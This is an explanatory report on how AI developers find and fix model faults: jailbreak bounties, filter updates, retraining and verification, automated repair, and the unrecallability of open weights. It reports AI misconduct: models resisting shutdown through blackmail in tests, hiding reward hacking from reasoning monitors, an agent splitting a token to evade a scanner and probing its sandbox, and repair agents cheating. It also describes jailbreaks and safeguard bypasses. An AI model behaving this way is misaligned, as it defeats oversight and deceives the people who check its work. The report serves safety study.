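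These figures are evidence that the filter is strong, but a developer whose filter is hard to break sees few successful attacks to learn from. The first person to find one may prefer to use or sell it rather than report it. Anthropic therefore runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. In 2025 it offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a dangerous field. Someone who needs 50 hours to find one would earn at most $520 an hour. Anthropic kept one round invitation-only so that it could respond to submissions promptly.

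Developers have other ways to find examples. Anthropic pays specialist companies to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and runs slower, more powerful monitors over past conversations. OpenAI trains an automated attacker to look for weaknesses in the agent built into its Atlas browser, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). If a developer discovers an attack itself and blocks it before anyone else finds it, the exposure window could be zero.

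### Reviewing a report

Jailbreak reports also need human review. Soon after Fable 5's launch, someone claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic did not accept that the result was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Training a filter on every such claim would block harmless behavior for no benefit. Reviewers also need to check the training examples, because *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could corrupt a filter by getting misleading examples into the rapid-response process.

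To decide which reports are urgent, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Reviewers score how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a case in the most severe class, and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

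### Published times from report to block

Developers have published few times for individual cases, and these cover different kinds of work.

| Case | Interval | Time | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Report to fix | Within one business day | Security flaws, with no known filter training |
| Bypass of Fable 5's filters, 2026 | Government order to restored access | 19 days | A new filter, with government review |
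| Overly broad biology filter on Fable 5, 2026 | Launch to announcement of the update | 59 days | New rules, new training data and a retrained filter |

The one-day fix followed a report from CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the attack combined conventional software flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, so the one-day figure is weak evidence of how fast OpenAI can retrain a filter. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports between May and August 2025, and OpenAI trained its classifiers further in response to some of them. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI has not published how long each fix took.

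Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. On June 12, three days after the launch, the government issued the order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the model returned on July 1. Anthropic has not said how much of the 19 days went into building the filter and how much into talks with the government. The withdrawal kept anyone from using the bypass on Fable 5 in the meantime, and the filter made it possible to restore service.

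Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Willison quoted a stronger argument, that the requests were ordinary defensive work and that a developer could not remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic's account partly supports this, since the new filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A quick filter update can correctly block the reported technique and still be too broad.

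Making a filter more precise seems to take longer than making it stricter. Fable 5 launched with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of rewriting the rules, consulting experts, retraining the filter and checking that it still caught dangerous requests. The August 7 update cut the number of diverted questions by about 85%, after the model had been available with the broader filter for about 40 days.

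A developer may also believe it has fixed a jailbreak when it has not. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) cites a security researcher who says that Anthropic marked a reported jailbreak as resolved, but that the same prompts still worked a few days before the company's stock-market listing. If this one person's account is right, a filter may never have covered the subject of the prompts, or a later update may have undone the fix. Developers can catch such a reversal by saving every reported attack and running it again before each release. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), from a center that coordinates reports of software flaws, describes a jailbreak with the same name that affected several AI services, though the technique may differ.

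### How much a delay of days matters

Blocking a jailbreak within days is useful if attackers need the model for longer than that. Anthropic bases its safeguards on the judgment that someone without expert training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. A block after five days would interrupt such a project. The company acknowledges that an attacker might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without the model. More generally, Peng and colleagues argue that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little harm, but may be inadequate when a single answer can do a lot of harm.

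In 2025 Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If each jailbreak stays available for five days on average, new ones can appear no more than once every 25 to 50 days, or once every 50 to 100 days if the average is ten. The estimate therefore depends on how often people find and publish new attacks and how fast Anthropic responds.

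### Misbehavior by the model itself

Peng and colleagues tested misuse by users, and their best filter took only the user's message as input. Such a filter can detect a jailbreak because the jailbreak is in the message, but when a model misbehaves unprompted, the user's message may be ordinary. For example, an input filter trained on the requests that came before GPT-5.6 Sol deleted people's files would learn to block routine programming work.

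A filter for such cases has to read the model's answers or proposed actions, as the monitors that block agents' actions do. The rest of the method could then carry over fairly well. A language model could turn one transcript of a wrongful deletion into a thousand variants with different commands, folders and tasks. It would also have to write harmless versions in which the user had asked for the deletion, because the same command can be right or disastrous depending on the conversation. For some faults, a fixed rule like Codex's check on deletion commands would be simpler than a trained filter.

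Developers would have an advantage in filtering out mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder, because the model isn't trying to get past the filter as a jailbreaker would. That advantage disappears with agents that look for ways around restrictions, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face attack.

Other misbehavior has no recognizable wording. "All tests passed" reads the same whether or not the model ran the tests, so a filter would need to check the claim against a record of what happened. Praise for a user's essay may be either flattery or deserved. Peng and colleagues assumed that someone could recognize a harmful answer after the model had given it. Without a reliable way to do that, generating a thousand variants of a doubtful case would only give a developer more doubtful cases.

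A filter that checks only conversations can miss useful evidence elsewhere. On July 28, 2026, UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers in network traffic during a cybersecurity evaluation of OpenAI's models. It stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour of detection.

Probes might eventually help detect misbehavior that looks innocent in the text, since they use the model's internal numbers as well as its words. But Cunningham and colleagues trained their probes on conversations already labeled as harmful or harmless. To train a probe to detect deception, a developer would first need enough known cases of the model deceiving someone.

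## Retraining the model and checking that the fix holds

A filter or a new instruction can stop misbehavior while leaving the model as prone to it as before. A developer has to change the model's weights to change that tendency. The usual method is fine-tuning, which is a small amount of further training on examples chosen for the purpose. Fine-tuning a small model can take less than an hour, but working out what to train on and whether the fix holds takes much longer.

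### How fine-tuning changes behavior

Developers start by collecting conversations in which the model misbehaved. They seldom have enough, so they get a language model to write similar situations. Each situation then needs a better response, which a person, another model or even the faulty model can supply. In the earlier notation, s is the system prompt, x the user's messages and θ the weights. Training on the better responses y lowers the quantity

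L(θ) = −Σ log P(y | s, x, θ)

Developers retrain a model by adjusting its weights in small steps to make better responses more probable. A variant called preference training shows the model a better and a worse response to the same request and widens the gap between their probabilities. The model uses the same weights for every request, so a step that removes one fault can change its answers to other requests.

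Retraining on examples of good behavior can work better when the examples include the model's reasons. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to prevent a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model faced a similar temptation and resisted it. This reduced the rate of misbehavior, averaged over three tests, only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the model also gave its reasons reduced it to about 3%.

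The developer then has to test whether the original fault is gone and whether retraining has damaged the model's other behavior. To be 95% sure that a fault occurs in less than a share p of cases, a tester needs about 3/p runs without a failure, so rarer faults need more testing. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-5.5 took destructive actions at a rate of 0.003%. Showing that a retrained GPT-5.6 Sol did so less often would take about 100,000 runs without a failure. That is feasible if each run is one short exchange, but if each is a ten-hour task, the model would have to work for a million hours in total.

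One reason to release the new version to a small share of users first is to get more test cases. If a product handles 100 million interactions a day, a 1% release provides a million a day. Suppose a fault occurs once in a million interactions, and a monitor reads everything and catches half of the cases. The developer then needs about six million interactions without a true flag, or six days, for good evidence that the fix has reduced the fault's rate. If the release went from 1% to everybody overnight, the 1% stage would give almost no information about such a fault.

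### Which steps take hours, days or months

Published durations differ mainly because they cover different parts of the work:

- Hours: A language model can write a few thousand examples in this time, and training on them can be quick. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, allowed about 30 minutes on one chip for each attempt to correct a small model.
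- Days: Developers need to try many versions before one works well enough. In the same study, an AI agent took about 60 hours to test more than 50 solutions on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8.
- Weeks or months: This is how long it can take to find the cause, repair the training process or observe the corrected model in limited use. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for roughly a month while staff repaired them.

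OpenAI took about four months to find out why its models kept mentioning goblins. According to its report *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when they measured a 175% rise in the use of the word "goblin" after the launch of GPT-5.1. The pattern didn't look alarming, so they had little reason to hurry. After GPT-5.4 came out in March, they investigated again and traced the habit to rewards for creature metaphors in the training for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality.

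OpenAI removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data, but too late for GPT-5.5, so that model needed the emergency instruction in Codex. A training fix can come too late for the next model as well as the current one.

### Fixes that are too narrow and training that spreads

Fine-tuning can teach a model to behave well in situations that resemble the test without improving its behavior much elsewhere. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on temptations like those in their blackmail test, its score on that test improved, but its behavior in separate automated audits did not. The test therefore became a less useful measure of the model's safety. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose production training included such examples, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

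Broader examples worked better. In one set, the model gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, whereas in the test the model itself faced the dilemma and could act on it. Despite this difference, the set produced the same improvement with a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did better in the audits. The researchers concluded that the original safety training had left a gap when the model worked with tools, because it had consisted almost entirely of chat. They still think narrow training makes sense for a narrow problem, such as one specific jailbreak.

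The goblins are an example of the opposite problem, in which the effects of training spread further than intended. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins, so a mention was about 78 times as likely in a Nerdy answer as in any other. OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. Some of the model's answers then became training data, which reinforced the habit. A correction can spread in the same way. A model that learns to ask before deleting files may start asking before every action, and a test that covers only deletions would not show this.

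### Editing the weights directly

Instead of training on examples, engineers can try to find the part of the model that produces a behavior and change it by calculation. Some behaviors correspond to a direction in the numbers that the model computes internally. If r is that direction, written as a vector of length one, and W is a table of weights in one layer, the edit is

W′ = W + α·r·rᵀ·W

This multiplies the layer's output along r by 1 + α and leaves the rest unchanged. Setting α to −1 removes the direction, and a positive α strengthens it. The calculation takes very little time once r is known, but many behaviors may have no single direction, and the change can affect later layers in ways the formula does not predict.

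There is little recent evidence on how reliably changing a model's internals directly can repair misbehavior. The AI agents in Chen and colleagues' study edited the direction associated with refusing requests, but they combined this with ordinary safety training to resist jailbreaks, so the result doesn't show how well the edits would work alone. To reduce sycophancy, Anthropic says the agents steered the model's internal numbers while it wrote, then used the less flattering answers as training examples, so the lasting change came from training.

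### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's account of the long-running internal model, published on July 20, 2026, covers the whole repair, from the first unwanted actions to restored access. Besides posting to GitHub against instructions, the model had tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an access token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them only when the program ran. It wrote, both in its reasoning and in comments to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

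After pausing access and turning the failures into tests, OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions, because its models' decline in this ability had probably contributed to the failures. The training kept the model within its limits for longer. This seems more promising than training it not to split tokens, since a persistent model could find another workaround. The whole-session monitor guards against the same weakness from outside the model by checking the steps together, since each step in the token case could look acceptable alone.

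Replaying old situations was a limited check. OpenAI used only a small set and acknowledges that a replay does not always reproduce the misbehavior, because the model's choices vary and the reconstruction is imperfect. In one of the misses that OpenAI rated low in severity, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine. The low rating may be partly due to luck, because the command happened to time out before it ran.

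The account gives only a few durations:

| Interval | What OpenAI gives |
|---|---|
| Time the model spent finding a hole in its sandbox | One hour |
| Time since access resumed, as of July 20 | "Several weeks" |
| First unwanted action to detection | Not given |
| Detection to pause | Not given |
| Length of the pause | Not given |
| Length of the retraining | Not given |

The case is therefore good evidence that a developer can carry out this sequence, but not of how fast it can do so. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since access resumed, but that is hard to interpret without knowing the number of sessions. By the rule above, 1,000 clean sessions would rule out only rates above about 0.3%, and only for misbehavior that somebody would have noticed.

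The fix also applied only where OpenAI had installed it. On the day it published this account, the company linked the break-in at Hugging Face to agents in its cybersecurity tests, which ran without comparable safeguards.

### Discarding three days of training

A developer that notices a problem during training has the simpler option of returning to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved earlier in the run. In February 2026 Anthropic saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview was reward hacking, or finding ways to earn rewards without doing the task. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also exploited a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

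Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint made before the model had learned these habits. The staff must therefore have noticed the problem within about three days of training, which is very fast compared with the incidents above. The checkpoint had neither habit, whereas further training with a penalty for addressing the reviewer might have taught the model to stop writing the notes while still trying to please a grader.

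Retraining the model on the same tasks would have taught it the same habits again, so Anthropic changed the tasks too. During the freeze in April, the company flagged more than 10% of its training tasks as faulty, including some that let the model cheat and some that did not work, and returned them to training only after repairing them.

Anthropic later tested how much such faults matter by deliberately training a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organizations' systems. Before this training, the same model did nothing as severe. This supports the decision to discard the three days, though training on 80 tasks chosen for their faults exposes a model to far more opportunities to cheat than a normal training run should.

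### When a correction hides the fault

Many monitors read a model's written reasoning, and they work well when that reasoning is candid. OpenAI's early study *CoT Monitoring* found that GPT-4o, given simple instructions, was very effective at spotting reward hacking in the reasoning of a more advanced model. But if developers use such a monitor in training and penalize the model whenever it flags something, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it.

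In October 2026 Google published figures from a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for cheating had accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives these results:

| Measure | Change during the run |
|---|---|
| Words about cheating in the reasoning | Down 61% |
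| Solutions with features typical of cheating | Up 26% |
| Share of cheats that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. Suppose the model cheated 1,000 times over a given number of tasks at the start of the run, and cheating then grew by 26%, as suspicious solutions did. The number of cheats the model didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459. A monitor that relied on the model's admissions could have caught at most 89% of cheats at the start and 64% at the end.

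In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

Anthropic tries not to train on written reasoning, but has done so by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning to the system that calculates rewards. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic traced the exposure to several misconfigurations and added technical safeguards during the April freeze.

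OpenAI also let graders see the models' reasoning in some of its training, but its analysis found no clear drop in how well that reasoning could be monitored. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis. Directly penalizing a model for mentioning cheating presumably puts more pressure on its reasoning than just letting a grader see it.

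A model can hide its cheating even when nobody penalizes it for mentioning the cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with a common penalty that keeps a model from drifting too far from its earlier version. Under this penalty, the model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

### Checks that would expose a hidden fault

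The most direct check is to examine what the model did. If it was supposed to write a program, a tester can run the program on inputs the model has never seen, or inspect it for code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer. Suspicious solutions rose by Google's own measure while talk of cheating fell, which a developer would notice by tracking both. The developer should also repeat the training without the correction, for comparison, and keep at least one test entirely out of training.

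A model's correct actions can mislead testers about what it has learned. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a game-playing agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Testers can tell these two behaviors apart only by moving the coin. Similarly, they can change one fact in a situation that once led to misbehavior and see whether the model responds to the change.

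Anthropic researchers varied the evidence in the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. In the original, the model had repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation. With stronger evidence that the systems were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A fix that only made it clearer to the model that the systems were real would therefore probably have failed. The monitor that reads finished transcripts would also have missed the case, because it treated the model's stated belief as true.

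Anthropic found no single root cause for this behavior, which its newer models still show, though less often. It found that adding more alignment tasks to training reduced this kind of biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. This is better evidence than a good result only in a simulation of the incident. Its pre-release tests now include a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without breaking the rules.

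### Automated repair

AI agents can now do much of the search for a training fix. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human help. The August study by Chen and colleagues covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and privacy violations, in open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

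For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed methods, trained the model and shared their results, for up to 48 hours. A separate program scored each attempt on three to five tests. On each test it calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method had closed:

closed = (score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on the third scored zero. This discouraged the narrow fixes described above. When the researchers had the agents optimize for only one test, the improvement did not generalize. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

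The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures where human researchers submitted ideas, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy scores.

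The trial on the unfinished Claude Opus 4.8 is more relevant to a deployed product. Claude Sonnet 5, a somewhat weaker model, looked for training data that would reduce all ten failures together without making Opus refuse more harmless requests or suspect more often that it was in a test. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. A developer that already has good tests for a fault might therefore get a promising fix in days. The trial did not show that the fix would survive further training or work in real use.

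Agents doing the repairs also need supervision. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in some it disguised forbidden training data. None of these attempts became a reported result.

Before the agents started, somebody had already noticed each of the ten failures, agreed that it was wrong and built several tests for it. Those steps are often the slow part of a real incident. Similar tests could be built for wrongful file deletion, because a program can check which files are gone. A model that quietly does worse work on certain tasks is much harder to score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that when work is hard to score, errors may escape both people and agents, leaving a developer confident in a repair that has failed.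 This could happen even if the agents were not trying to deceive anyone.

Some faults also appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, as with OpenAI's long-running model. The agents in the August study could try about 150 methods because each took half an hour to train and the tests were short. If each test took two days, running 150 in sequence would take 300 days. Running them in parallel would be faster, but the agents would have fewer earlier results to guide each new attempt.

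## Why released weights cannot be recalled

A developer that retrains an open-weight model can publish the new weights, but it cannot make anyone install them or delete the old ones. A correction to a served model reaches everyone once the developer's servers run it, except customers who stay on an old named version. Nobody can tell when the last faulty copy of released weights has stopped running, so the exposure window has no definite end.

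### Where the copies go

Developers usually release weights by uploading the files to Hugging Face. People then download them, often through software that fetches a model by name and keeps it on disk. Further copies soon appear in other places:

- Other accounts upload the same files again, which creates mirrors. One account on Hugging Face, called "backups", keeps copies of other people's models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 685 billion parameters.
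- Volunteers make compressed copies by storing each weight with fewer digits. A model with seven billion weights takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per weight but only 3.5 GB at four bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the site's own figures, counts 28,531 copies of Alibaba's Qwen models in GGUF, a format popular for this purpose. Qwen's developers had published 54 of them.
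- Developers elsewhere fine-tune the model for their own purposes and publish the result. Constellation Research quotes a count of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day in the first seven months of 2026.
- Companies and individuals run private copies, sometimes on machines with no internet connection. Nobody knows how many there are.

A correction to the original does not pass to its descendants. Write θ₀ for the original weights and Δ for the changes somebody made by fine-tuning. The descendant's weights are then

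θ₀ + Δ

If the developer publishes corrected weights θ₁, the descendant does not change. Its maintainer can repeat the fine-tuning from θ₁ or add the old changes to the new weights, giving θ₁ + Δ. The second option takes little computation, but the two sets of changes may interfere, so the maintainer has to test the result. Many descendants probably have no active maintainer, since about 86% of all models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times.

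### Which corrections are left

Most fast corrections depend on controlling the computers that run the model, and the developer gives up that control when it releases the weights.

| Correction | Served model | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | The developer changes it for new conversations in its own product | Whoever runs the copy writes the instructions |
| Filter | The developer runs it beside the model | The developer can publish a filter, but others can leave it out |
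| Rollback | The developer swaps versions on its servers | Each owner decides whether to go back |
| Account ban | The user loses access | A user needs no account to run a copy |
| New version | The developer replaces the old one | Only owners who install it benefit |
| Warning | It supplements the other corrections | It helps owners who see it and act on it |
| Removal from a hosting site | The developer has no need of it | It stops new downloads from that page |

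UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses control over access, safeguards and withdrawal. The developer also loses much of its ability to detect problems. It does not receive transcripts from private copies, so it cannot run a sampling monitor on them and has to wait for somebody to report a fault.

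Companies that run open models for paying customers can still use every correction in the table on their own service. This could protect many users of the largest models, which are too big for most people's computers. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and would take up 160 GB even at four bits per weight. If it had a serious fault, Z.ai could ask the main hosting companies to switch versions, and a cooperative company might do so within days. But Z.ai could not require them to, because it released the model under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it.

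### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Gemma

In December 2023 the Stanford researcher David Thiel reported on child abuse images in a dataset that developers used to train image generators. His team identified an older version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit images. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), the company Runway created this version, 1.5, with funding from Stability AI.

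Runway removed the model from its original Hugging Face page in late August 2024, about eight months after Thiel's report. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes the company as calling this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. Thiel had been urging developers to withdraw such models, but Runway did not present the removal as a safety measure.

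The model remained easy to find after its removal. By September 7, 2024, a community account had an apparently identical copy on the same site, Hugging Face, and the copy's page showed 2.36 million downloads in November 2025. When a user complained on the site's forum in July 2025 that the original page was gone, someone replied with a link to a copy. Another mirror, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, was still up in August 2026, two years after the removal. The download count does not measure how many people used the model, since automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, but it does show that use continued after the takedown.

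Google acted much faster with Gemma, its family of open-weight models, but it too left other ways to use them. On Friday, October 31, 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn published a letter complaining that Gemma had invented accusations of sexual misconduct against her. Within hours, Google announced it was withdrawing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*). Google said it had not meant Gemma for factual questions from consumers.

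Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). Anybody who had downloaded the weights could also keep running them, and those copies could still produce the same false accusations. Closing the route that casual users were most likely to take was sensible containment, but it did not correct the model. Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025) announced a second letter on November 21, complaining that Google had failed to respond meaningfully.

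### Removals by hosting sites

A hosting site can also remove a model that someone else has modified. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose maker had removed its safeguards and advertised it for cyberattacks. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November that the same account still offered another GLM-5.3 without safeguards, and that other accounts offered similar models. In July, the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed.

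Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed for breaking into systems or writing malicious code. They do not clearly cover a model that simply no longer refuses requests, and the developer of one tool for removing refusals argues that doing so only turns a model into "an answering machine". Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and kept the others. Even a strict policy would apply only to its own site. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users uploaded more than 5,000 models that imitate real people to Hugging Face in 2025, after another site, Civitai, banned them.

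People make new copies for ordinary reasons too. Microsoft's removal of its Mage-Flow image models in July 2026 disrupted users' work, so they began sharing mirrors, according to 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*. A developer that withdraws a model for safety reasons would have to persuade users like these that the danger outweighs the inconvenience.

Takedowns still help somewhat. A person who has to search for a copy may give up, and removing the best-known page keeps newcomers from choosing a faulty model by accident. Takedowns are much less effective against someone looking for that particular model.

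### How quickly users change versions

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly users replace a faulty open model with a corrected one. Download counts are the closest evidence. According to The AI Wire, none of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026 was new that year, and 13 dated from 2022. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* attributes this to companies building small, stable models into their products and leaving them there. Larger models can last too. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) found that people downloaded Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, both from 2024, more than 500 million times in 2025.

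However, Hugging Face (2026) reports that interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. Both findings can be true if most models fade quickly but a few are built into products and used for years. Faults in those few models would be the hardest to eliminate.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many copies of a model are running. An automated system may download the same model every day, while a company that downloads it once and runs it for three years is counted once. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) provides weekly download histories for 851,000 models. Researchers could use them to see whether downloads of a faulty version fall after a corrected one appears, but not whether anyone deleted the old files.

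The number of owners who never install a fix can matter more than the average time the others take to install it. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 copies of a model are running and each wrongly deletes something once a year. The developer publishes a fix, which 90% of owners install after an average of 30 days and 10% never install. In the first year, the owners who install it suffer about 7,400 wrongful deletions before they do, and the owners who never install it suffer 10,000, with another 10,000 every year after that. Halving the average installation time would prevent 3,700 deletions in total, whereas persuading half of the remaining owners to install the fix would prevent 5,000 a year.

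### Safeguards built in before release

Developers of open weights have more reason to look for faults before release because so few corrections work afterwards. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 while selected security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A developer could also offer a model as a service for a while before publishing the weights. How much the service reveals depends on its traffic. If it handles a million interactions a day, and a monitor reads them all and catches half of the faulty ones, two weeks will almost certainly reveal a fault that occurs once in a million interactions. With 10,000 interactions a day, there is a 93% chance that the monitor never flags the fault in that time.

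Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can remove such safeguards by training the model further. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make a safeguard last by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They tested the models on relatively harmless biology questions as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons.

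Their filter for training data had two stages. A keyword search let through the roughly 92% of documents that contained few or no suspicious terms. A small classifier then sorted the rest into dangerous material and ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on either filtered or unfiltered text. For one version, they skipped the classifier and discarded everything the keyword search caught.

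For comparison, they took models trained on unfiltered text and applied circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous subjects. They then trained each model on specialist texts to try to teach it the missing knowledge.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens (word fragments). That was more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after training could withstand. The filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' ability in other subjects. Its effect also lasted through further training on ordinary encyclopedia text, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This durability matters because many owners fine-tune a model for innocent reasons and could disable a safeguard by accident.

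The protection has limits:

- A filtered model could still answer the questions when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination they tested withstood further training and supplied passages together.
- The researchers concede that 300 million tokens is not very much. They expect good specialist text to be harder to obtain than computing power, and note that the dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make.
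- The models were small, had no training as chatbots, and took mostly multiple-choice tests. A larger model that can search the web might be harder to protect.

The method is also much less promising for misbehavior that a model shows unprompted. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data, and their models sometimes became easier to manipulate. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering can suppress precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not general tendencies such as being offensive or going along with a harmful request. Flattery and careless deletion look more like tendencies. A developer also has to choose what to filter before training, so filtering cannot correct a fault found after release.

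### What users gain from keeping their copies

The same permanence protects users from unwanted changes. People who relied on Claude Code in the spring of 2026 had no say when Anthropic lowered the tool's default amount of reasoning. A company that runs its own copy of an open model can keep the version it has tested for as long as it likes. It can also keep its data private and adapt the model to its work, which AISI counts among the benefits of open weights.

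Outsiders can study an open model in ways that a served model does not allow, and they can repair their own copies. The AI agents that reduced ten kinds of misbehavior in August 2026 did most of their work on small open models. Someone with similar tools could repair a private copy before the developer had confirmed the fault. The repair would help only people who installed it, but they could install it even if the developer had gone out of business.

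Hugging Face relied on this independence in July 2026. When it tried to analyze the attack by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked its requests, so it used the open model GLM-5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that such systems can help stop millions of further attacks. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that no outside company can restrict. It is weaker evidence about whether open models help defenders more than attackers, since Hugging Face has far more expertise in AI than most victims.

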